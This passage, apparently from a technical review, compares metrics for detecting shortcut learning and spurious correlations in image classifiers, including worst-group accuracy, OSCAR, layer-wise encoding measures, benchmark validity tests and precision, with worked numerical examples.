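|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 37 |
| Last layer retrained | 0.39 | 71 |
| Connections removed with PruSC | 0.18 | 73 |

Retraining the last layer nearly doubled WGA, while the mean score barely changed. The neurons still encoded the patch, but the new last layer combined them differently. The two repaired networks have almost the same WGA, although one's mean score is less than half the other's.

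A low score does not guarantee a high WGA either. A vision transformer trained on the same images had a mean score of only 0.23, but its WGA was 16 per cent. Le and colleagues found that its neurons tend to respond to more scattered regions, which lowers the overlap with any one feature.

At least in vision transformers, Grad-CAM heat maps can highlight different regions from those whose removal changes the prediction. Kang and colleagues recalculated their token scores from Grad-CAM maps and compared them with the scores from removing patches. The correlation was never above about 0.33, and for A-TSI it was close to zero.

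### Encoding and forgetting in each layer

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, define their measures using test errors, so the measures are directly based on the networks' behaviour. They train one network on clean data, in which the spurious feature does not predict the class, and another on skewed data, in which it does. They also train hybrids, in which some layers learn from clean data and the others from skewed data. They test every network on clean data.

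In the simplest case, a network has two parts, the layers that produce its representation and the last layer. Let E(r, l) be the test error when the representation comes from data r and the last layer from data l. Then

- spurious-feature encoding = E(skewed, skewed) − E(clean, skewed)
- core-feature forgetting = E(skewed, clean) − E(clean, clean)

Encoding measures how much the skewed representation leads the last layer to use the shortcut. Forgetting measures the extra error that remains when the last layer learns from clean data. Suppose the error is 25 per cent with both parts skewed, 5 per cent with both clean, 15 per cent with only the last layer skewed, and 9 per cent with only the representation skewed. Encoding is then 10 points, or half of the 20-point increase, and forgetting is 4 points, or a fifth of it.

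Tsoy and Konstantinov divided four architectures into six blocks of layers and moved the boundary between clean and skewed training one block at a time. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and a ten-class task made by blending a handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 picture. In the ten-class task, a strong digit that nearly always matched the class raised the error of a ResNet-18 from 4.3 to 25.3 per cent. The first five blocks accounted for practically all of the encoding but only about 24 per cent of the forgetting, and the last layer accounted for the rest.

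Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that early layers mostly encode spurious features and later ones mostly forget core features. The word "forget" may be misleading, because training the last layer on clean data removed about three quarters of the extra error, even though the other layers had learned from skewed data. Most of the core information was therefore still available in the representation.

They also checked whether the measures predict which layers to adjust when training on skewed data. The measures helped predict the effect of changing a block's learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps, and of freezing all blocks except one, but not the effect of changing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This is a stronger check than most region or neuron scores have had, but the method requires clean and skewed versions of the training data, and it cannot find an unknown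 shortcut in a finished classifier.

### Comparing heat maps between networks

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes OSCAR, a method that compares three networks: the network under test (T), one trained on the same task with balanced data (B), and one trained to predict the suspected spurious attribute, such as gender (A). For each network, OSCAR divides the test images into regions, ranks the regions in each image by heat map strength, and takes each region's median rank across the images.

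It then calculates how closely T's ranking follows A's after allowing for what both share with B. If r_TA, r_TB and r_AB are the ordinary correlations between the rankings, this partial correlation is

(r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)).

For example, correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.5/0.69, or about 0.72. A high value suggests that the tested network uses the regions that reveal the attribute, beyond those it needs for the task.

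Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR only on two-class tasks, using portraits, chest X-rays and brain scans. They gradually added training images that broke the link between the class and the person's gender or sex. As WGA rose, OSCAR's partial correlation fell, becoming negative for the portraits and approaching zero for the X-rays. A probe of the portrait network's representation did not track the change in behaviour. It could recover gender almost equally well after biased and balanced training, although WGA was much higher after balanced training.

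Reducing the influence of the regions that OSCAR had linked to the attribute raised the WGA of a ResNet50 on portraits from 20.8 to 74.8 per cent, while using randomly rearranged maps gave 21.1 per cent on average. On X-rays, the same method raised WGA by about 4 points in one network and lowered it by about 1 point in another. The regions seem to matter for the portraits, but the evidence for the X-rays is weak.

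OSCAR requires labels for the attribute but not for where it appears. This is useful for X-rays, where people may not see the cues that reveal a patient's sex. OSCAR also requires roughly aligned images, because it compares the same region across the whole test set. Cropped faces meet this condition, but most ImageNet photographs do not.

### From a region to a wrong class

Most of these measures track the true class or the location of a response, so they do not identify which wrong class a feature favours. If noise lowers the probability of "waterbird" from 0.9 to 0.6 in a 1,000-class classifier, the lost 0.3 could go to one other class or be spread over all 999. The two-class tests of OSCAR and the neuron score avoid this problem because the lost probability can only go to the other class.

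The result also depends on which images are tested. Singla and Feizi add noise to images of the feature's own class, which measures the harm from damaging a cue. The patched-ship experiment showed that testing only such images can miss a shortcut that already makes the network misclassify images of other classes.

Misleading backgrounds are also a problem for the token scores. Suppose a forest leads a network to label a waterbird as a forest bird. Removing a patch of forest then raises the probability of "waterbird", so the patch has a negative influence and lowers A-TSI. This may be one reason why A-TSI was lower on the misclassified images for two of the three networks.

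A tester could instead measure the influence on a wrong class j, using images with y ≠ j:

Δ_k(j) = p_j − p_j,₋ₖ,

where p_j is the probability of class j for the whole picture and p_j,₋ₖ is its probability without patch k. A large positive value outside the box would mark a part of the background that pushes the prediction towards j. Removing all such patches together and counting how many predictions of j disappear would connect the map to directed errors.

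The ten-class experiment by Tsoy and Konstantinov would need even less extra work. Its clean test images carry randomly chosen digits, so in about nine in ten images the digit conflicts with the true class. The class associated with each digit is known, so each hybrid network's directed error rate would be the fraction of these conflicting images that it assigns to the digit's class.

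## How the metrics compare across tasks

The metrics require different labels or images, and the value for a classifier without any shortcut depends on the metric.

| Metric | Labels or images needed | Value without a shortcut | Effect of adding classes | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | class and cue of every test image | no fixed value | more groups, so chance lowers the minimum | which wrong class the classifier chose |
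| Accuracy on conflicting images | the same, plus each cue's associated class | the accuracy on comparable feature-free images | many more groups to fill | the cause of the errors |
| Directed error rate | the same, plus the predicted class | the rate on comparable images without the cue | the rate expected by chance shrinks | pairs of classes that look alike |
| Excess directed error rate | the same, plus comparable images without the cue | 0 | more cues to test, each with its own control | errors from a missing cue |
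| Spurious score | copies of test images with the cue added | near 0, if the edit does no damage | the threshold of 1/K falls, so smaller changes count | whether the predicted label changes |
| Shape bias | images that combine two classes | no fixed value | more answers match neither cue | images assigned to a third class |
| AUC on Spurious ImageNet | photographs of the cue without the object | 1, which a classifier with a shortcut can also reach | depends on whether the cue has a class of its own | which class the classifier predicts |
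| Spurious gap | images ranked by the strength of the cue | near 0 | more cues for people to annotate | false predictions of the class |

### Whether the metrics agree on the same models

The best way to test whether the metrics agree would be to report WGA and a directed error rate for the same models on several tasks. No published study seems to do this, though one may have been missed because the directed error rate has no standard name. The tasks would need at least three classes, since with two the directed error rate equals one minus the accuracy on conflicting images.

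The closest substitute is a set of confusion matrices that Lynch and colleagues published for ERM networks on Spawrious. In the hard one-to-one variant, the most common confusion is labelling dachshunds as labradors. The test dachshunds stand in snow, which was the labradors' main training background. The networks also label bulldogs as breeds whose main training background matches the bulldogs' test background. Every breed has the same number of images, so class imbalance can't explain these errors. Here, low accuracy and directed errors point to the same shortcut. But the test has no neutral background, so the networks might mistake some of the dachshunds for labradors on any background.

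Metrics can rank methods differently even when they are calculated from the same group accuracies. Zhao and Zhang compare training methods on UrbanCars, the car data set with two spurious features. The accuracy of one method, DDB, drops by 1.9, 0.5 and 0.1 points when the background, the object or both fail to match. Their own method has larger drops of 4.2, 7.4 and 4.9 points, but its in-distribution accuracy is 93.0 per cent, compared with 86.4 for DDB. It therefore still scores higher on images where neither feature matches, at about 88 per cent compared with about 86 for DDB.

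*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), a paper on a training method, reports that WGA also tracks what a network encodes. In one experiment, each class has its own colour. A varying share of the class's training images have that colour, and the test images are coloured at random. As the share rises, WGA falls, and images of the same class in different colours end up further apart in the network's representation. This agreement can fail when a repair changes only the last layer, as it did between WGA and the neuron spurious score on the skin images.

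### Whether benchmarks agree on the best method

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, asked whether WGA ranks training methods in the same order on different data sets. They used published results from SubpopBench, a library for comparing training methods. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, built it to test 20 methods on 12 data sets, training over 10,000 models. (This is not the group that planted noise patterns in training images.)

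Bell and colleagues correlated the methods' worst-group accuracies (WGAs) between each pair of benchmarks. The correlation was only mildly positive between Waterbirds and CelebA, and it was negative between Waterbirds and NICO++. DFR, the last-layer retraining method proposed by Kirichenko and colleagues, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++.

How closely the benchmarks agree depends on which runs are compared, however. *Change is Hard* lists results for 17 methods run without any group labels, and DFR is the best of them on both Waterbirds (89.0 per cent) and NICO++ (38.0 per cent). Across those 17 methods, the correlation between the two benchmarks is about 0.39, but it falls to −0.12 without DFR. The correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA is about 0.30. The benchmarks still agree only weakly, but there is little evidence that they rank methods in opposite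 orders.

NICO++ is also a poor benchmark for worst-group accuracy (WGA), which is the minimum accuracy over all groups. Its 60 classes and six contexts give up to 360 groups. Two methods have a WGA of exactly 33.3 per cent in all three runs, and another has exactly 25.0 per cent. These values suggest that the worst group has very few test images. In a group of 12, one image would account for the difference between 25.0 and 33.3 per cent.

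### Testing the benchmarks themselves

Bell and colleagues propose three tests that a benchmark should pass:

- A network trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different training methods should get different WGAs.
- The benchmark should agree most with other benchmarks whose difficulty comes from a spurious feature to a similar degree.

For the third test they define a statistic, K (not the number of classes), which depends on the model as well as the data:

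K = log [P(labels of the worst group | reweighted network) / P(labels of the worst group | ERM network)].

The reweighted network has the same architecture as the ERM network but is trained with more weight on images from small groups. If it gives the correct class of an image a probability of 80 per cent and the ERM network gives it 20 per cent, the log ratio for that image is log 4, or about 1.4. A high K means the spurious feature makes the task harder for ordinary training. As intended, K rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

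The table gives results for some of the benchmarks. Spread is a standard deviation in percentage points. The last column shows how fast agreement with other benchmarks declines as the difference in K grows, so a higher value is better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups with ERM | Spread in WGA between methods | Decline in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
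| MultiNLI (text) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |

ImageNetBG fails all three tests, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. Bell and colleagues made Animals vs. Plants as a check, with a spurious feature (the continent where the photograph was taken) that networks can hardly detect.

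Networks can use a feature even when a dataset built around it fails as a benchmark for worst-group accuracy (WGA). ImageNetBG, for example, comes from ImageNet-9, where swapping the background lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 5 points. A paired test can detect an effect of that size even when no group has clearly lower accuracy than the rest.

The third test also has weaknesses. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, so the two should agree almost by construction, which probably raises both of their scores. K may also respond to more than spurious features. It is slightly higher for CheXpert than for Waterbirds, even though *Change is Hard* lists CheXpert as having rare classes and rare attributes but no spurious correlation. Giving more weight to small groups also helps with rare classes, so K cannot distinguish that problem from spurious correlation.

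Only a few of the 22 methods Bell and colleagues compared had both a high median worst-group accuracy and little variation between benchmarks. The four they name are group DRO and three methods that rebalance the training data or the last layer's training.

They advise anyone with a new data set to calculate its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best there. The usual practice is to choose the method with the best average over all benchmarks. In their test, the new recipe beat the usual practice on most data sets, but the gains were small. Over the eight data sets where they tried both, the recipe averages 71.8 per cent WGA and the usual practice averages 71.5. Choosing the method with the best average over only the valid benchmarks gives 72.3, so finding the closest benchmark added nothing on average.

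### Precision and images drawn into a class

WGA is a form of recall, since it measures how many images of a true class the classifier finds. The precision of class j is the share of its predictions of j that are correct:

precision of j = P(y = j | ŷ = j).

Every image wrongly labelled as class j lowers the precision of class j, whichever class the image came from. In the invented bird example, the classifier gives the label "forest bird" to 261 of the 300 forest birds, but also to 46 waterbirds and 95 desert birds. "Forest bird" has the highest recall of the three classes, at 87 per cent, but the lowest precision, at 261/402, or 65 per cent. The other two classes have a precision of about 81 per cent. WGA identifies desert birds as the class the classifier recognises worst, while precision shows that other birds are most often mistaken for forest birds.

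Overall precision also counts false predictions on images without the cue, so it is worth calculating precision for each background separately as well. The precision of "forest bird" is 58 per cent in the forest, 69 per cent on sand and 71 per cent on water. The lower precision in the forest suggests that the background leads the classifier to label other birds as "forest bird".

In a task with many classes, precision can reveal a problem that hardly affects average accuracy. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of cartons and 49,950 images of other classes. If a watermark makes a network label 1 per cent of those other images (about 500) as "carton", average accuracy falls by at most 1 point, but the precision of "carton" can be no higher than about 9 per cent.

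Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between WGA and worst-case precision (the lowest precision of any class) on the data sets for which they show this comparison. Models that did better on the worst group tended to make less reliable predictions for at least one class. They warn that this matters in medicine, where a false alarm also does harm.

This trade-off can arise without a shortcut. Suppose a test has 100 portraits of blond people and 900 of others. One classifier finds 60 of the blond people and wrongly labels 9 others blond, so the lower of its two class accuracies is 60 per cent and its precision for "blond" is 87 per cent. A second classifier finds 90 of the blond people but wrongly labels 90 others blond. Its lower class accuracy is 90 per cent, but its precision is only 50 per cent. The two may rely on gender equally and differ only in how readily they predict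 the rare class.

Precision also changes with the mix of classes in the test set. If forest birds were ten times rarer in the bird example, the precision of "forest bird" would fall from 65 to about 16 per cent, but the directed error rates would not change because the classifier would still classify each kind of bird as before.

### Choosing between models

The way researchers use the validation set to choose between versions of a network affects WGA so much that results from different papers are hard to compare. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, and *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) both report WGA for ordinary ERM training, as do two of the papers above:

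| Source | Waterbirds, ERM (%) | CelebA, ERM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* | 64.9 | – |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.1 | 57.6 |
| Zhao and Zhang | 72.6 | 47.2 |
| Joshi and colleagues | 80.1 | 78.7 |

The results for CelebA span more than 31 points, which is larger than the improvement most papers claim for a new method. Joshi and colleagues chose their training settings by WGA on a validation set with group labels. This probably raised WGA but lowered average accuracy, since their ERM network has an average accuracy of 83.4 per cent on CelebA, compared with the 95.6 per cent reported by Zhao and Zhang.

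Yang and colleagues measured how much WGA is lost when nobody has group labels for the validation set. They compared several rules for deciding when to stop training with an ideal rule that always picks the best WGA:

| Rule for choosing | Average loss in WGA over six data sets (points) | Loss on CelebA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 4.4 |
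| Highest worst-class F1 score | 5.1 | 13.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, and the F1 score combines precision and recall. Worst-class accuracy loses the least on average across the six data sets, but all six have only two classes, so the comparison doesn't cover multi-class classifiers.

The rule can also fail when the validation set contains the same strong correlation as the training set. If 98.5 per cent of each class's validation images are aligned, a network with an accuracy of 96 per cent on aligned images and 30 per cent on conflicting ones has a class accuracy of 95 per cent. A network that scores 78 per cent on both has a class accuracy of 78 per cent, so the rule would select the network with the shortcut.

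Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested methods under similarly difficult conditions, with little data and a very strong correlation that was also present in the validation set. So few images conflicted with this correlation that choosing settings became unreliable even with group labels. In their tests, methods based on explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and DFR, although Bell and colleagues count group DRO among the most consistent methods. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, instead of using it from the start.

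### Two classes and more than two

Joshi and colleagues built two data sets with four classes each. SpuCoAnimals has landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs, with land, water, indoor and outdoor backgrounds as their spurious features. In SpuCoSun, the scene is the core feature and an object is the spurious one. Its classes are recreational, residential, cultural and infrastructure scenes, and the associated objects are sports equipment, fruit and vegetables, baked goods and containers. In each class, 98.5 per cent of the training images contain that class's object.

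The table compares ERM with PDE, a training method that uses group labels. Joshi and colleagues weight average accuracy by each group's share of the training set.

| Data set | Classes | Groups | ERM: WGA (%) | ERM: average (%) | PDE: WGA (%) | PDE: average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 80.1 | 97.8 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 78.7 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 56.8 | 96.4 | 84.3 | 92.2 |
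| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 39.0 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 78.7 |
| SpuCoSun | 4 | 16 | 29.3 | 96.0 | 67.6 | 77.7 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the gap between average accuracy and WGA grows with the number of groups. For PDE, the gap is 1 to 2 points with four groups, about 8 to 9 with eight, and 10 with sixteen. Some of this increase is due to chance. SpuCoSun, which has sixteen groups, has about 250 test images per group. If every group had a true accuracy of 78 per cent, the lowest measured accuracy would still be about 73 per cent on average, so nearly half of PDE's 10-point gap could be sampling error.

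Changing the number of classes always changes other properties of the task. UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals both have eight groups, but ERM's average accuracy is 20 points lower on SpuCoAnimals, which suggests that its classes are harder to recognise in the first place. The networks used for the two datasets were also pretrained differently.

The meaning of a low WGA depends on the number of classes. With two classes, a WGA of 29 per cent would be well below guessing, so something must be pushing predictions towards the wrong class. With four classes, guessing gives 25 per cent, so a network that could not recognise the worst group at all might score about the same. The high average accuracy on SpuCoSun makes a shortcut the more likely explanation, and a directed error rate would show whether it is the right one. Calculating this rate would need no new labels, because the object in each test image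 and its associated class are known.

Some papers change the metric when they change the number of classes. Zhao and Zhang report WGA on their two-class tasks, but plain accuracy on a balanced test set for two ten-class tasks, coloured digits and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In a balanced ten-class test, about a tenth of the images are aligned. If a network classifies all of those correctly and scores 35 per cent overall, its accuracy on conflicting images is about 28 per cent, and its accuracy on the worst of the 90 conflicting groups may be far lower. By contrast, *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses WGA for five-class coloured digits as well as for Waterbirds and CelebA.

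Zhao and Zhang conclude that methods without labels for the spurious feature do relatively better when there are more classes. On the ten-class digits, their method reached 89.0 per cent and ERM reached 35.2. Mussard and colleagues had found almost the opposite. With twelve classes, no method without group labels significantly beat ERM.

The two studies hold different quantities constant. Zhao and Zhang fix the total share of conflicting images, at 0.5 per cent in this comparison. Mussard and colleagues keep a fixed share of the images in each conflicting group, at least 5 per cent. With two classes, about 5 per cent of a class's training images then conflict, but with twelve classes there are eleven such groups and the share rises to at least 35 per cent. The correlation therefore weakens as they add classes, which would help ERM. Researchers studying the effect of more classes need to report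 which quantity they hold constant.

### The strength and variety of the cue

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* also tests a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird in training, so the network cannot learn from the data whether to use the bird or the background. ERM's WGA falls from 64.9 per cent on the standard version to 46.4 on this one, and its average accuracy falls from 90.7 to 74.8.

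The same change in shortcut strength can affect tasks very differently. When Zhao and Zhang raised the share of conflicting training images from 0.5 to 5 per cent, ERM's accuracy rose by 47 points on the coloured digits but by only 16 on the corrupted photographs. A few conflicting examples may be enough to learn the shape of a digit, while objects in photographs vary much more.

Joshi and colleagues compared two versions of SpuCoSun that differ in the spurious cue. In one, each class is associated with a single kind of object, such as golf balls, and in the other with three, such as golf balls, basketballs and tennis balls. Networks learn the single kind faster, and ERM's WGA is lower with it, at 21.9 per cent compared with 29.3. But two methods that infer the groups from a network's early behaviour did better with the single kind. JTT, for example, scored 63.5 per cent with one kind of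 object and 55.8 with three. These methods assume that the network learns the spurious feature first, which is less likely to hold when the cue is varied. A benchmark with a simple cue can therefore exaggerate both the harm from shortcut learning and the benefit of these methods.

### Models that never trained on the benchmark

Sarridis and colleagues compared 194 vision-language models on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. The table shows rank correlations between the models' properties and their results.

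| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models appear less affected by spurious features on CelebA, but results on UrbanCars show no relationship with model size. In 26 comparisons where only model size changed, the larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25. Its worst-group accuracy (WGA) on UrbanCars was higher in 12 cases and lower in 13. Six models ranked in the top 20 on both bias benchmarks, whereas two unrelated rankings would share about two, so the benchmarks agree weakly.

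Splitting UrbanCars by image type helps explain the result. The correlation between model size and accuracy is 0.52 on images where both the background and the object match the car, and 0.16 on images where neither does. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models use context better, which helps when the context matches the car but may not when it is misleading.

The difference between the two benchmarks has been attributed to the number of spurious features, one in CelebA and two in UrbanCars. That is possible, but the benchmarks also differ in their images, since CelebA consists of portraits and UrbanCars of cars pasted onto backgrounds. Both have only two classes. Changing the text descriptions of the classes also raised the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 0.05 to 0.19.

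### How much reliance is reasonable

All of these comparisons treat any use of the spurious feature as a fault. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* instead compares a model's reliance on a feature with that of an optimal classifier, which makes the best possible use of all the evidence. If the background predicts the class, an optimal classifier will use it to some extent, and only reliance beyond that counts as bias.

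Suppose landbirds and waterbirds are equally common, the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of images, and the background and the bird's appearance are independent within each class. A land background then favours "landbird" by 19 to 1. If a bird on land is blurred and its appearance favours "waterbird" by 4 to 1, the best answer is still "landbird", with a probability of 83 per cent. If the bird is clear and its appearance favours "waterbird" by 99 to 1, the best answer is "waterbird". An optimal classifier would therefore make some directed errors, mostly on birds that are hard to see.

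Adding classes can make the background stronger evidence. If 5 per cent of the images in each of ten classes are conflicting, spread evenly over the nine other backgrounds, a misleading background favours the class it usually appears with over the true class by 171 to 1. The background would then outweigh even the clear bird. With a thousand classes, the odds would be about 19,000 to 1. If each conflicting group is instead 5 per cent of the size of the aligned group, as in the design by Mussard and colleagues, the odds are 20 to 1 for any number of classes.

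The right baseline depends on where people will use the classifier. If the correlation will disappear, the background carries no information, so the best amount of reliance is zero. A balanced test set assumes this case. If the correlation will persist, ignoring it lowers accuracy. On SpuCoSun, PDE raised WGA from 29.3 to 67.6 per cent, but average accuracy on images distributed like the training set fell from 96.0 to 77.7 per cent.

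Researchers can calculate the optimal classifier only when they know exactly how the data were generated, as in artificial tasks. For photographs, they can train a network on balanced data to see what little or no reliance on the shortcut looks like, but they have no comparable way to find out how much would be reasonable.
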